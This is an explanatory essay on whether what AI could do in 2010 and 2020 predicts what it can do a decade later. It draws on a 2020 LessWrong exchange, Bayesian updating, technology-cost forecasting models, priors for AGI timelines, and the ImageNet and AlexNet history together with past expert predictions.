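# How much the state of AI in one decade tells us about the next, and why deciding what AI can do today is a different question

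## The 2020 exchange and the argument in it

AI forecasting means estimating what artificial intelligence (AI) systems will be able to do at some future date. The obvious starting point is what they can do now, but people disagree about how much that helps in forecasting ten years ahead. A more everyday task is judging whether an existing method will work on a problem someone has today, with the data they have.

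In spring 2020, a user of LessWrong, an internet forum about reasoning and the future of AI, posted a practical guide to the problems that neural networks, the dominant kind of AI system, could be expected to solve. Another user replied that the state of neural networks in 2010 had been only "weakly informative" about 2020, that 2020 would probably be no better a guide to 2030, and that solving practical problems now was a separate matter. The reply's two sentences about decades contain a fairly complete argument, but following it requires a few terms from machine learning.

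### Neural networks and how people measure them

A neural network is a large mathematical function made from many copies of a small one. The small function, called a neuron, takes some numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results to a constant, and passes the sum through a simple rule *s*:

output = s(w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ)

The usual choice for *s* keeps positive sums as they are and replaces negative ones with zero. For example, if a neuron has inputs 2 and 1, weights 0.5 and −3, and a constant of 1, the sum is 1 − 3 + 1 = −1, so the output is 0. If the second weight were −1 instead, the sum and the output would both be 1. Neurons pass their outputs to other neurons. With enough neurons and the right weights, the whole function can turn the brightness values of a photograph into the word "cat", or a stretch of text into a guess at the next word.

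The weights and constants are the network's parameters, and training sets them. A program repeatedly runs the network on examples, measures how far its outputs are from the right answers, and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Engineers choose the arrangement of the neurons, the rule *s* and the measure of error. Aquila Consortium's *Why neural networks don't work and how to use them* calls these "hyperparameters" to distinguish them from the weights. The distinction matters because an engineer can keep the same arrangement of neurons, train it on different examples, and get a network that does something else.

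Compute is the number of arithmetic operations needed to train or run a model. The largest version of GPT-2, a text-predicting network that OpenAI released in 2019, had 1.5 billion parameters. Each parameter requires roughly one multiplication and one addition per fragment of text, so processing a fragment takes about three billion operations. Training covers billions of fragments and takes further operations to work out how to adjust the parameters.

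In this report, a capability is a kind of task that an AI system can carry out to a stated standard. "Plays chess" needs a standard before it counts as a capability, such as making legal moves, beating a beginner or beating a grandmaster. Researchers often set the standard with a benchmark, which is a set of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing systems. One benchmark is a collection of old Atari video games. *March 2020 News* (2020), a newsletter on Gwern.net, reported that a system called Agent57 had reached the median human level across these games, including the notoriously hard Montezuma's Revenge.

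The Agent57 score is part of a snapshot of what AI systems can and cannot do at one date. It does not show a trend, which is how a measured quantity has changed over several years, or what caused the improvement. The newsletter's author used details of how Agent57 was built to consider where this line of research was going. The system needed a great deal of practice and seemed to combine nearly every technique its makers had, so the author asked whether the whole approach was a dead end.

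### A chess game and a guide

The practical guide grew out of an argument about chess. Slate Star Codex's *A Very Unlikely Chess Game* (January 2020) described a match between the blog's author, Scott Alexander, and GPT-2. The programmer Shawn Presser had trained the model on a large archive of games written in standard notation, in which "e2e4" means moving the piece on e2 to e4. GPT-2 produced moves by predicting how the text of a game would continue, and its input was only letters and digits, without a board or the rules.

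Alexander, who plays chess once every couple of years, won. GPT-2 did well in the opening and then lost its queen for nothing. A reader who went through the game thought this was probably because Alexander's clumsy first moves looked like a standard opening, so the network gave the standard response, which was a blunder in this slightly different position. The same reader played GPT-2 and checkmated it in 29 moves. The project had taken about a week, and Gwern Branwen, who had passed the idea to Presser, thought there were easy ways to improve it, such as including the position of the pieces with each move. Alexander found it strange that a text predictor could play at all, but wrote that he still didn't know how impressed people should be.

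A machine-learning practitioner writing as George3d6 thought the answer was "not very". Much smaller networks had played chess more than two years earlier. George3d6 reasoned that if a small network can learn a task, a general-purpose one with far more parameters should be able to learn it too, and would have been astonished if GPT-2 had failed. The guide was meant to help other people make this kind of judgment. Its four rules of thumb cover problems ranging from those that another machine-learning method has already solved to those that no human can solve but whose inputs fully determine the answer.

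The forum version of the guide began with a long complaint about people who worry about AI, whom George3d6 sorted into three camps. The first followed the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who argues that machines far more intelligent than people could be a grave danger. The second worried about existing uses of AI, such as facial recognition and targeted advertising, for which George3d6 blamed governments, laws and careless users. The third camp, the guide's main target, was people frightened by "new" abilities that machine learning had possessed for years. George3d6 treated the Bostrom camp with more respect, but complained of never having seen its view argued consistently from start to finish.

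The guide pointed to an earlier attack on that view, *Artificial general intelligence is here, and it's useless*. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means software that can do the full range of intellectual work that people do. The essay starts by observing that Earth already has more than seven billion general intelligences, most of them cheap to hire, and that hardly anyone thinks a shortage of people holds the world back. It argues that civilisation advances by using existing tools to make better ones, which takes materials, money and time however clever the designer is. Somebody would also have to give a superhuman system real resources before anyone could find out whether its ideas worked. One reader replied point by point that artificial minds might be much faster than human ones, much cheaper, or better at working together, and that if developers cannot test such a system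 properly before using it, that is more reason to worry.

Neither side of that dispute needed to forecast what neural networks would be able to do. George3d6 had set the question aside in the essay's opening paragraphs, saying that discussions of how far existing algorithms and hardware could be extended always end in "what ifs". The essay granted the hardware for the sake of argument and attacked the usefulness of the result. So when the practical guide appeared, opening with its criticism of the Bostrom camp, the dispute had still not addressed how far the technology would go.

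### The reply

The commenter who replied was probably a forum member called Vaniver. George3d6 credited Vaniver in the same thread with a point made in the reply, that a claim that could come true in many ways will not have one tidy chain of reasoning behind it. The commenter then observed that Bostrom's position is about the future, and gave the example of self-driving cars. The commenter allowed that the state of such cars in 2020 does bear on whether anyone will be selling them in 2030, but said there is "no hard evidence" on the matter and even provisional conclusions take careful reasoning. The commenter then made the comparison between decades and added that all this is "a very different question" from how to solve practical problems now.

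The commenter called the present "weakly informative", not useless, and presented the conclusion about 2030 as something it "seems reasonable to expect". The reply also did not predict that the AI of 2030 would be powerful. If the state of the art in 2020 is weak evidence about 2030, then GPT-2's blundered queen and its competent openings are both poor evidence of whether AI will be feeble or formidable at the end of the decade.

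Language models later became much better at chess. In 2023 the researcher Nicholas Carlini reported that a newer OpenAI model, GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, played at roughly the level of skilled humans, though OpenAI had designed it to write English. The comparison with GPT-2 is loose, since the GPT-2 chess player was a hobby project and the newer model was a commercial product. Still, nobody could have predicted from Alexander's game when that improvement would come.

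### The argument in steps

Written out, with the parts that the commenter left unsaid, the argument runs as follows.

1. What neural networks could do in 2010 told an observer little about what they would be able to do in 2020.
2. The year 2020 stands to 2030 roughly as 2010 stood to 2020.
3. So what neural networks can do in 2020 tells an observer little about what they will be able to do in 2030.
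4. Judging which problems AI can solve now rests on different evidence from a forecast about 2030.
5. So an answer to either question cannot stand in for an answer to the other.

The claim about 2010 is empirical, and the record can settle it once someone defines "little". George3d6 partly disagreed with it. By 2010 researchers were already training networks on graphics chips, which do many calculations at once, and using convolutional networks, which apply the same small filter across every part of an image. George3d6 cited a 2006 paper that had both. If the methods behind the next decade's progress were already easy to see, an observer in 2010 had more to go on than the reply suggests. The force of this objection depends on whether "the state of neural networks" covers only the tasks that networks could perform in 2010 or also the knowledge of which methods were promising. The objection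 is strong against the claim that *nothing* known in 2010 pointed to 2020, but much weaker against the narrower claim that the tasks networks could perform in 2010 revealed little about 2020.

Whether the two decades are alike is also an empirical question, but nobody could answer it in 2020. The commenter drew the parallel without giving a reason for it. The decades could have differed because the field had matured and the 2020s would mostly extend known methods, or because progress was speeding up and 2020 would be an even worse guide than 2010 had been. George3d6 leaned towards the first view and answered the commenter with a short list of things that neural networks would do by 2030, adding that little else was likely to cause much excitement, apart from audio processing. Most of the decade has now passed, so both the parallel and the list can be compared with events.

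Step 3 is an inductive inference from those two claims. One earlier decade went a certain way, so the next probably will too. A single case is weak evidence for a pattern. The conclusion is also limited to snapshots, so it doesn't rule out other kinds of evidence. *Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), an essay on Gwern.net about the effects of making neural networks larger, said that the 2020s would depend on how much people invested in scaling and how fast compute grew. This is reasoning from the inputs to AI development, and someone could accept the first three steps and still think it a sound way to forecast.

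The claim about different evidence is mostly conceptual. A question about the present can be tested by training a network on part of the data, trying it on the rest, and counting the errors. No experiment in 2020 could test a claim about 2030 that way. Teachers of the subject had long handled the practical question without any forecast. *When to Consider Neural Networks* (2004), a slide from an MIT artificial intelligence course, recommends them when the input is raw data such as sensor readings, the data may be noisy, the form of the function to be learned is unknown, and people don't need to understand the learned result. An engineer could apply that whole list without an opinion about AI in 2014. The practical advice in George3d6's guide could also be separated from the argument about the future. *When to Assume Neural Networks Can Solve a Problem* (2020), a version published that April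 by the machine-learning company MindsDB, drops the complaint about AI worriers and keeps all four rules. The two kinds of evidence do overlap, since a benchmark score can inform both a purchase today and a forecast tomorrow, but different evidence would settle each question.

Step 5 makes a claim in each direction. A hospital can't use a forecast about 2030 to decide whether a network can read its scans this year, and the difference in evidence is enough to show that. To show that what works now doesn't settle what will be possible, the argument also needs the claim that the 2020 snapshot is a poor guide to 2030. If it were a good guide, the practical answer would help a lot with the forecast, however different the two questions were.

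One reader in the thread treated the two questions as separate. This reader, a self-described big fan of the Bostrom position, also agreed with George3d6 that GPT-2's chess games should not have surprised anyone, because people already knew that neural networks could do that sort of thing. George3d6 ended the answer to the reply by saying that the guide had been about what was doable in the present and that expectations for the future were "not really that related". The two sides therefore agreed that the questions were separate. They disagreed about how much the state of AI in 2010 showed about 2020, and how much its state in 2020 showed about 2030, and neither had said how to measure that.

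## What "weakly informative" means

Nobody in the 2020 thread defined "weakly informative", but there are two good ways to define it precisely. For a yes-or-no claim, we can measure how far an observation should move someone's confidence. For a quantity such as a price, we can measure how far off a forecast will probably be.

### How far an observation should move an estimate

Suppose someone gives a claim a certain probability and then sees something relevant to it. The size of the change should depend on the likelihood ratio, which is how probable the observation is if the claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false. The standard rule for updating, Bayes' rule, is a multiplication:

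odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 40% corresponds to odds of 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged. An observation is weakly informative about a claim when the ratio is close to 1.

In an example with invented numbers, a forecaster gives a 40% chance that AI will solve a certain task within ten years, and then watches the best current system fail at it. If AI will solve the task within the decade, it probably hasn't done so yet, so the chance of seeing a failure is still high, at 80%. If AI will not solve it in that time, the chance is 95%, with the other 5% allowing for a lucky pass or a badly marked test. The likelihood ratio is 0.80/0.95, or about 0.84, so the odds fall from 0.67 to 0.56 and the probability from 40% to about 36%.

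An engineer with a different task also starts at 40%, but for the claim that existing methods can solve it this week. The engineer tries them and they fail. If existing methods were up to the job, a competent trial would almost always have succeeded, so the chance of a failure is only 2%. If they were not, it is 95% as before. The ratio is now about 0.02, and the probability drops from 40% to about 1.4%. (The tasks have to differ for both people to start at 40%. For a single task the ten-year claim should start higher, because it covers everything solvable this week and more.)

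So "AI fails this task today" is weak evidence about the next ten years and nearly decisive about this week. The difference comes from the horizon, the time between making a forecast and the date it is about. With a longer horizon, a larger share of the tasks AI will have solved by the end are ones it fails now, so the ratio is closer to 1.

Successes are more informative than failures. On the forecaster's numbers, the system has a 20% chance of passing if the ten-year claim is true and a 5% chance if it is false. Seeing it pass would therefore raise the probability of the claim from 40% to about 73%. Engineers seldom lose the ability to build something they have already built, so a success today is good evidence about the same task later, though not about harder ones. The reply's argument is therefore strongest for tasks AI can't yet do.

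A snapshot contains many observations, and weak ones can add up. Ten independent failures, each with a ratio of 0.84, would lower the forecaster's estimate from 40% to about 11%. But failures are rarely independent. GPT-2 played chess without any explicit record of where the pieces stood, and that one gap could have caused blunders in ten different games. If so, one fix could have removed all ten, and we would learn little more from ten losses than from one about how well language models will eventually play.

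None of this implies that progress will be fast. With the same ratio of 0.84, someone who starts at 5% ends at about 4%, and someone who starts at 90% ends at about 88%. A person who accepts that the present is weakly informative can still think AI will stall, but can no longer cite today's failures as their main reason.

### How quickly a forecast widens

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, measured how cost forecasts get less accurate the further ahead they go. They used yearly records for 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, industrial chemicals and Japanese beer. Many covered only 15 or 20 years.

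They worked with the logarithm of cost, so that a steady percentage fall becomes a steady downward step. If *y* is the logarithm of the cost in a given year, their basic model is

*y*(this year) = *y*(last year) + μ + shock

where μ, the drift, is the average yearly change and the shocks are random, with a standard deviation of *K*. Statisticians call this a random walk with drift. It resembles a hiker who means to descend the same distance every day, gets blown up or down the slope, and starts the next morning from wherever the wind left them. The shocks therefore accumulate. Analysts who simply draw a straight line through the logged costs treat each shock as a blip with no effect on the following year, and this makes the distant future look more certain than it is.

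To forecast τ years ahead, Farmer and Lafond average the yearly changes over the last *m* years and assume that this average will continue. The forecast can then go wrong for two reasons. New shocks arrive every year, and they add τ*K*² to the variance of the error. The estimated drift is also slightly wrong, because past shocks distorted it. That mistake has a variance of *K*²/*m*, and since the forecaster repeats it every year, it adds τ²*K*²/*m* by the end. Together:

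variance of the forecast error = *K*²(τ + τ²/*m*)

With *K* = 0.3, close to the values for hard disks (0.32) and laser diodes (0.29), and ten years of data, the standard deviation one year ahead is 0.3 × √1.1, or about 0.31. Converted from logarithms, that is a factor of about 1.4. Ten years ahead, the standard deviation is 0.3 × √20, or about 1.34, which is a factor of 3.8. About two times in three, the true cost in ten years would be within a factor of 3.8 of the forecast. Half of the ten-year variance comes from error in the drift. A longer record would reduce that error, but even if the drift were known perfectly, the ten-year factor would be 2.6.

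These figures are somewhat optimistic for two reasons. A real forecaster has to estimate *K* from the same few years of data, which multiplies the expected squared error, in units of the estimated *K*, by (*m* − 1)/(*m* − 3). For ten years, that is about 1.3. Good and bad years also tend to come in runs.

To see how much this mattered, Farmer and Lafond made more than 6,000 forecasts from different points in the past, each using only the preceding six years of costs, and compared them with actual costs up to 20 years later. The squared errors grew with the horizon as the formula predicts, but they were about twice as large as predicted. Adding a correlation between one year's shock and the next made the model match the errors. They chose the strength of the correlation to fit these same errors, so some of the agreement comes from the fitting, although a single value had to work for all 20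 horizons. With that correlation, the one-year factor in the example stays at about 1.4 and the ten-year factor rises to about 6.

How useful a forecast is when it misses by a factor of 6 depends on how much the quantity changes. In Farmer and Lafond's data, the logarithm of hard-disk cost fell by 0.58 a year, which is a factor of about 330 over a decade. A forecast that extended that trend and missed by a factor of 6 would still be far closer than one that assumed no change in cost. Using 33 years of data on solar panels, Farmer and Lafond estimated about a 5% chance that the 2030 price would be at or above the 2013 price. They accept that trends sometimes break, but found the breaks too small and too rare to make forecasting hopeless.

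That success came from extrapolating trends, though. Estimating the drift takes at least two costs, today's and one from *m* years ago, and a snapshot contains only today's. As *m* shrinks towards zero, the term τ²/*m* grows without limit. Someone in 2020 who had a list of what neural networks could do, but no idea how fast it was growing, was much worse off than Farmer and Lafond's forecaster. Records of past performance, or of the growth in compute, would have given them a trend to extrapolate.

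These results are harder to apply to AI because Farmer and Lafond forecast the cost of a unit of something, such as a watt of solar capacity, and there is no agreed unit of what AI can do. They also began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose full records showed no clear improvement, including nuclear electricity, which became more expensive. A forecaster in the past could not have known which ones to drop, so the test may make the method look more accurate than it is.

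The fastest-improving technologies were also the most erratic. DNA sequencing improved the fastest and had a *K* of 0.83. With ten years of data, the simple formula gives it a ten-year factor of about 40. Rapid progress in AI would not by itself make its next decade easier to predict.

### Many routes to one outcome

The commenter also said that the case for worrying about AI is disjunctive, so no single tidy argument sums it up. A disjunction is true if at least one of its parts is true, while a conjunction is true only if all of them are. "Self-driving cars will be on sale in 2030" is a disjunction, since any of several companies could make it true. "Self-driving cars will be on sale in 2030 because Uber developed them" adds a condition, so it can only be less probable. Many real cases mix the two. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives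 the example of a disaster that happens if two conditions hold together or if a third holds alone.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that six companies each have an independent 15% chance of selling self-driving cars by 2030. The chance that all six fail is 0.85^6, or about 38%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 62%. Someone who bets against each company would probably win any given bet, but should still expect at least one company to succeed. It is therefore a mistake to ask for a single story of how the cars will arrive, because each particular story is probably false.

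This is another reason present failures can be weak evidence. If one of the six companies gives up, the chance that at least one succeeds falls only from 62% to about 56%. But this depends heavily on whether the routes really are separate. Suppose all six companies need the same change in the law, which has a 50% chance of passing, and each would then have a 30% chance of success. Each company's chance is still 15%, but the chance that at least one succeeds is now about 44%. If the law doesn't pass, none of the six can succeed.

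A sceptic can object that calling a claim disjunctive is an easy way to make it look probable, and there is good evidence for this worry. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler argued in *Support Theory* (1994) that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves. Spelling out the ways something could happen raises its judged probability, and spelling out the alternatives lowers it.

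Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, found the effect in doctors. They described a 67-year-old man with a heart attack to 52 expert physicians in Tel Aviv and asked each for the probability of one of four outcomes. The average answers were 14% for dying in hospital, 26% for leaving hospital but dying within a year, 55% for living between one and ten years, and 69% for living more than ten years. Exactly one of these must happen, so the averages should total 100%, but they totalled 164%. When the researchers gave medical students only two possibilities, surviving the hospital stay or not, the averages totalled 99%. This suggests that the doctors underrated the possibilities nobody had mentioned, rather than overrating whatever they were asked to judge.

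Listing six ways an AI system could cause a catastrophe, while leaving "none of this happens" as a single possibility, can easily lead to the same error. Redelmeier and colleagues suggest breaking up the alternatives in equal detail. For the cars, that means listing the ways all six companies could fail together, such as a hostile regulator or sensors that stay too expensive, alongside the ways one of them could succeed.

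A longer list isn't always more misleading, however. In another of their experiments, young doctors at Stanford judged the possible causes of a patient's abdominal pain. Those who saw two named illnesses and "none of the above" gave the last option a probability of 50%. Others saw three more illnesses by name, and they gave those three and "none of the above" a combined 69%, though this covered the same possibilities. The extra names may have reminded them of diagnoses that the first group had forgotten, but the experiment did not test which group was more accurate.

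People can make the opposite mistake with conjunctions. Yudkowsky's *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* gives the example of statistician Nate Silver's 2015 forecast that Donald Trump had a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver had listed six stages Trump had to pass and given each a 50% chance. By the time Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed four of them. Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put it at 74%.

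Yudkowsky's main objection is that the probability for each stage should assume success in all the earlier ones, and a candidate who has already won four times is stronger than the one Silver had in mind at the start. People also tend to give middling probabilities to anything they are asked about, so a long enough list of stages will make almost any outcome look impossible. One reader replied that top forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, routinely split questions into stages and did well. That suggests the fault lies more in careless numbers than in splitting up the question, and the same applies to listing the routes to an outcome.

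### Forecasting without the snapshot

If what AI can do now is weak evidence about the distant future, a forecast has to start from something else. One option is to treat every possibility as equally likely, because nobody knows. In *Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Davidson worked out what this assumption implies for AGI, counting only software that costs no more than a person doing the same work.

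We can treat each year since 1956, when AI research began, as a trial with a fixed but unknown chance of producing AGI. If we consider every value of that chance equally likely, Laplace's rule puts the probability of success in the next year, after *N* years of failure, at 1/(*N* + 2). That gives 50% for the first year and 91% for the first ten years combined. These odds are absurd, because hardly any ambitious research project succeeds that quickly. They also change if the trials are months instead of years. "Every outcome is equally likely" is a strong assumption, and the answer it gives depends on how we divide up the outcomes.

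Davidson kept the structure and replaced the 2 with a larger number, *D*, chosen from history:

probability of success next year = 1/(*N* + *D*)

Before any work begins, the chance of success in the first year is 1/*D*. Davidson chose *D* using comparisons such as how long other ambitious scientific goals had taken and how often a technology has transformed work and society. He arrived at values between 100 and 1,000, with 300 as his best guess. With *D* = 300 and 64 years of failure by the end of 2020, the chance for 2021 was 1/364, and the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 was about 4%.

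Davidson then adjusted for the unusually fast growth in the inputs to AI research. If the number of AI researchers is growing by 11% a year, compared with 4% in a typical scientific field, each calendar year should count as nearly three trials. That raises the figure to 8%, and a similar adjustment for compute raises it to 15%. A weighted average, which also gave some weight to AGI being impossible, came to 8%, with a range from 1% to 18%. Davidson called the result a "semi-informative prior". A prior is a probability someone holds before looking at particular evidence, in this case how good AI systems are and how fast they are improving.

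The only fact about AI's abilities left in the calculation is that AGI does not exist yet, and its effect depends on a person's starting estimate. Decades of failure are a good reason to doubt someone who thought AGI would be easy, but almost no evidence against someone who always expected it to take a very long time. If *D* is 100, the 64 years of failure cut the yearly chance from 1/100 to 1/164. If *D* is 1,000, they cut it only from 1/1,000 to 1/1,064.

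Davidson's percentages date from about the start of 2021 and depend heavily on judgments about which parts of history resemble AI. Davidson also acknowledges that some people consider the omitted evidence the most important. Omitting it distorts the short-term probabilities most. The AI systems of 2020 were so far from AGI that even a small probability for the following year was too high. When Davidson ruled out AGI before the end of 2028, the probability for 2036 fell by roughly half, but the longer-term probabilities changed less.

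## How well AI in 2010 foretold AI in 2020

The argument starts with the claim that knowing what neural networks could do in 2010 was little help in forecasting what they could do in 2020. This is easiest to check in image recognition, because researchers ran nearly the same contest every year from 2010 to 2017 and published the scores.

### The same tasks ten years apart

The contest used part of ImageNet, a collection of more than 14 million photographs that people had sorted into over 20,000 categories. Contestants trained their programs on about 1.2 million of the photographs, in 1,000 categories. Each program then made five guesses for each new photograph, and made an error only if all five were wrong. The 2010 winner had an error rate of 28.2%. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives 3.57% for the 2015 winner and 2.25% for the 2017 winner. The organisers ended the contest after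 2017 because there was little left to measure.

A trained person mislabels about 5% of the test photographs. That figure comes largely from Andrej Karpathy, a Stanford graduate student who labelled some by hand in 2014 to compare people with programs. A program that beat Karpathy's score did not necessarily see as well as a person in general, because the test only involves choosing a label from a fixed list, and many of the labels are breeds of dog.

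*Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019) reports that nobody entered a deep-learning system (a neural network with many layers) in the ImageNet competition in 2010 or 2011, so an observer in 2010 would have found no ImageNet score for such networks. The winning entry in 2010 used support vector machines, which separate categories by drawing a boundary between them, based on image measurements that engineers have chosen.

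Neural networks had some practical successes by then. According to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, a system built by the computer scientist Yann LeCun at one point read more than a tenth of the cheques deposited in the United States. But LeCun and others had got poor results with networks on larger, more complicated images. The article's writer took an AI course at Princeton in 2008 and came away thinking that neural networks were a backwater.

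Other tasks changed about as much over the decade. Around 2010, a good speech recogniser got roughly a quarter of the words wrong in recordings of ordinary phone calls. By 2017, systems from Microsoft and IBM got 5 or 6% wrong, close to the rate for professional transcribers. In 2010, Google Translate pieced together phrases from documents that people had already translated. Google moved it to neural networks in 2016, and its translations became much more fluent. In the board game Go, the strongest programs of 2010 needed a head start of several stones to beat a professional. In 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, four games to one with no head start.

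Two of the best-known systems of 2020 had no real counterpart in 2010. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and could write a passable news article, answer questions or produce a short program after seeing a few examples of what the user wanted. Language models existed in 2010, but mostly as parts of other systems, such as speech recognisers, which used them to choose between words that sound alike. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory methods could measure them. Biologists had run a contest on that problem since 1994, but in 2010 programs still did poorly on proteins unlike any whose shape was already known.

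The forum commenter called 2010 a poor guide to 2020 in the spring of 2020, before two of the decade's largest surprises. The first came at the end of May, when OpenAI published GPT-3, and the second in November, when DeepMind announced AlphaFold 2's results.

### What AlexNet changed

Most of the improvement in image recognition followed from one contest entry in 2012. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, at the University of Toronto, built a convolutional network now known as AlexNet. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* describes the network and compares it fairly with earlier methods by reporting its results on the original 2010 test. AlexNet's error rate on that test was 17.0%, compared with 28.2% for the 2010 winner and 25.7% for the best result published in between. In the 2012 contest, the Toronto team's best entry had an error rate of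 15.3%, and the runner-up's was 26.2%. The Toronto team trained part of its entry on extra photographs, but without them the error rate was still only 16.4%.

A forecaster who relied on the trend before AlexNet would have missed by a wide margin. The winning error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 25.8% in 2011. If it had kept shrinking in the same proportion, it would have reached about 15% in 2017, nearly seven times the actual figure. Two contests make a very short record, of course, but one more year of the older methods would only have made the forecast gloomier, since the 2012 runner-up did slightly worse than the 2011 winner. (The categories changed a little in the early years, so small differences between contests mean little.)

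AlexNet differed from its rivals mainly in how much of the system was trained. Vision researchers usually designed measurements by hand, such as counts of edges at different angles, and trained only the last step, which turned the measurements into a label. AlexNet took in raw brightness values, and training set all 60 million parameters in its eight layers. This works only if the network is large enough to learn useful measurements and doesn't simply memorise the training photographs.

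The team chose the neurons' rule *s* that is now usual, which replaces negative sums with zero, instead of the smooth curve that was standard then. In a trial on a smaller set of images, a network with the new rule reached the same error rate six times faster than one with the smooth curve. To keep the network from memorising the photographs, the team trained it on shifted and mirrored copies of them. They also switched off a random half of the neurons in two of the layers at each step, so that no neuron could depend on particular others being there. Training took five to six days on two graphics chips made for video games.

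Understanding AI notes that AlexNet differed little in structure from the networks LeCun built in the 1990s. A network LeCun described in 1998 had seven layers and 60,000 parameters. AlexNet had one more layer and a thousand times as many parameters. In the 1990s no chip could have trained a network of AlexNet's size, and nobody had enough labelled photographs to train it on.

Other researchers adopted the method quickly, and by 2014 nearly all the contest entries used deep learning. But programs improved more at some tasks than at others. Russakovsky and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, found that errors in naming the object had fallen by a factor of 4.2 since the contest began, while errors in a harder event, which also required programs to mark where the object was, had fallen by a factor of only 1.7.

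### What informed people expected

Weeks before AlexNet's win, the economist Robin Hanson, a former AI researcher, went to a conference on reasoning under uncertainty. The demonstration that impressed him most was a program that wrote sentences about short videos. Judges rated 26.7% of its sentences as true of the video, and 7.9% as describing something that mattered in it. In *AI Progress Estimate*, Hanson called this "actually pretty impressive" given how hard the problem was.

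Hanson asked a few people who had worked in the field for 20 years what share of the distance to human-level ability it had covered in that time. They roughly agreed with Hanson's guess of 5 to 10%, and hadn't noticed any acceleration. At that pace, the remaining distance would take 180 to 380 years. Hanson concluded that human-level AI was probably at least a century away "at current rates of progress".

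This forecast extrapolated a trend, so it used more information than a snapshot. But the trend came from people's impressions of a distance that nobody can measure, and the forecast assumed a constant speed. Hanson kept asking experts until 2017. None of those who answered in 2012 had noticed any acceleration, but between 2014 and 2016 four reported some, with two in robotics, one in data analysis and one in language. Two others, in human vision and constraint reasoning, thought progress was slowing. In 2014 Peter Norvig, a research director at Google, said that speech recognition and machine translation had gone from unusable to usable in 20 years.

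Progress by 2020 can't refute a forecast about the next century or more, but it does count against the assumed pace in at least some fields. Hanson's rate implies that AI should have covered another 2.5 to 5% of the distance to human-level ability during the 2010s, which is hard to reconcile with its progress in image recognition, speech or Go. The rate may have been about right for robot hands. In 2014 the roboticist Aaron Dollar estimated that robotic grasping had covered less than 1% of the distance in 20 years, although Dollar had seen progress speed up.

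Karpathy (2012) gave a gloomier assessment in *The state of Computer Vision and AI*, written in October, the same month that Krizhevsky presented AlexNet in Florence. It discussed a photograph of Barack Obama secretly pressing a foot on a scale while another man weighs himself. To get the joke, a viewer needs to know how scales work, that some of the people visible are reflections, that the man can't see Obama's foot, that people worry about their weight, and that presidents don't usually do this. Karpathy called the state of the field "pathetic" compared with that task.

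Karpathy also considered and rejected the suggestion that much more data and some refinements to training would be enough. He thought machines might need bodies and years of experience in the world. His pessimism about the task held up for the rest of the decade, since no system in 2020 could reliably explain such a joke. His diagnosis failed in 2023, when OpenAI showed GPT-4 explaining jokes in photographs after training it on text and images, without giving it a body.

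A year after Karpathy's post, the economist Carl Benedikt Frey and the machine-learning researcher Michael Osborne estimated in *The Future of Employment* (2013) how many jobs computers might take over in the coming decades. In one sentence, they wrote that the tasks computers could do depended on whether a programmer could write rules for every contingency. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, quotes that sentence as a failed forecast. He observes that deep learning proved it wrong, because people now use language models for many tasks without anyone understanding the calculations inside them.

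Taken alone, the sentence deserves that criticism, but Frey and Osborne go on to argue almost the opposite. Two pages later they write that computers are no longer confined to tasks people can reduce to rules, and are spreading to every non-routine task for which large amounts of data become available. They also cite an earlier assessment that had become outdated. In 2003 the economist David Autor and colleagues had listed driving through city traffic and reading scrawled handwriting as tasks not routine enough for computers. Ten years later, Frey and Osborne thought engineers understood both well enough to automate many related tasks.

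Frey and Osborne's list of what would stay difficult for computers did less well. In *Future of Employment Presentation Slides*, they expected social intelligence, creativity, and perception and manipulation to hold computers back. Image classifiers passed Karpathy's score two years later, and GPT-3 was writing poems by 2020. Still, Frey and Osborne were thinking partly of robots handling objects in cluttered places, which remained hard. They were also looking decades ahead, and hedged accordingly. Electronic Design's *Computers are coming for 47% of our jobs* quotes them as expecting computers to help mathematicians and creative scientists more than replace them, though full replacement was possible in the long run.

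Even in 2016, when everyone in the field knew about AlexNet, it was hard to see what would come next. Andrew Ng then led AI at the Chinese technology company Baidu. In *What Artificial Intelligence Can and Can't Do Right Now*, a guide for executives, Ng (2016) explained that nearly all recent progress came from one kind of system, which takes an input and quickly gives a simple response, such as a tag for a photograph or a transcript of a recording. Ng's rule of thumb was that AI could probably automate any mental task that takes a typical person less than a second, "either now or in the near future". The great weakness of these systems was that they needed huge numbers of labelled examples, and Ng saw no clear path yet to higher levels of intelligence.

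Erdil points out that Ng's table of what AI could do has nothing about answering questions, reading comprehension, generating images, programming or mathematics, the abilities that seemed most important in 2025. GPT-3 could do some of these to a modest standard only four years after Ng's article. OpenAI had largely avoided the weakness Ng described, because a text predictor can learn from ordinary writing, where the next word serves as the label.

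Erdil treats the omissions as evidence that forecasters go wrong when they extrapolate from present abilities. This is a little unfair to Ng, whose title includes the words "right now" and who was telling executives what they could buy. His table was an accurate account of AI in 2016, but it gave readers almost no hint of the abilities that would matter most nine years later, even though Ng was one of the best-informed people in the field.

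### Hindsight and the choice of examples

These cases could make the decade look less predictable than it was. Erdil chose Hanson, Frey and Osborne, and Ng to illustrate a mistake, and Karpathy's post is well known partly because of what happened next. Essays are unlikely to mention forecasts from 2010 that were accurate but dull.

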